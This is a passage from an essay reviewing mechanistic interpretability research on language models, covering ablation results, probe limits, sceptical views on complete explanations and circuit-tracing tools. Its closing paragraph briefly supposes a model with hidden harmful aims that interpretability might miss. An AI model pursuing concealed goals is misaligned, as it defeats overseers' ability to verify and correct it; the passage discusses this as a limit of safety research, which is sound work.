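Removing the J-space reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but had essentially no effect on multiple-choice knowledge questions or judgements about whether a sentence is acceptable. Anthropic lists fluent speech, simple facts and correct grammar among the things the model does without it. This limits what the work can contribute to the dispute in linguistics, because Chomsky and Piantadosi disagree about grammar, which the model seems to handle mostly in the part of its activity that the lens doesn't reach.

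The paper takes its idea of a workspace from a theory of the brain in which information becomes conscious when many processes can use it. The experiments don't depend on that comparison. Anthropic invited comments from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they mention that the report was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Their scrutiny is useful, but it isn't the same as another laboratory repeating the experiments.

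### Can anyone finish the description?

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review the field and conclude that it is still far from achieving its aims. They consider existing explanations partial and say they cover processes simpler than the abilities that make the models interesting, such as keeping track of what other people believe. Most explanations apply only to a narrow set of abilities, prompts or units. In one project they describe, researchers used GPT-4 to write a short description of what each unit in GPT-2 responds to. The descriptions fitted more than 1,000 units well but failed for the vast majority.

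Their reading of the successes is sometimes generous. They cite a classifier that used the activity in one layer of a small model to tell true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, and conclude that the model itself determines whether a statement is true. Like any probe, the classifier shows only that the information is there, not that the model uses it. They also describe the step from Dallas to Texas to Austin as symbolic reasoning. The interventions do show a chain of separate steps, but the steps are symbolic only if they follow rules that operate on form, and the graph doesn't show whether they do.

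Some researchers doubt that a complete description is a sensible goal. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that a system this complex may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and they would rather study its large-scale patterns. Lillicrap and Kording had made a similar argument about Go and balloons. Neel Nanda, who worked out the algorithm for modular addition, has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his colleagues at Google DeepMind explain that they now work on problems where partial understanding is useful and they can measure progress.

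Other researchers still think the larger goal is worth pursuing. Lindsey and colleagues call their method a stepping stone and expect to replace it. They report that when the method works, a trained person can usually see the overall mechanism within an hour or two. Researchers from five organizations have replicated and extended this work, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, presents their results. Another approach is to train networks that are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) forced most of a small model's weights to be zero and found compact circuits for simple tasks, but they had not managed to do this at the size of a leading model.

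The sceptics have a strong argument against a complete description, but it doesn't rule out a correct account of one task, such as adding 36 and 59. Incompleteness matters more to someone who wants to be sure that a model has no hidden aims, since the harmful process could be in the part nobody has described. When Anthropic released its circuit-tracing tools, it acknowledged that understanding of these systems lags far behind their abilities. Lindsey and colleagues warn that if they found nothing wrong with a model using their method, that would be only modest evidence that the model was safe.
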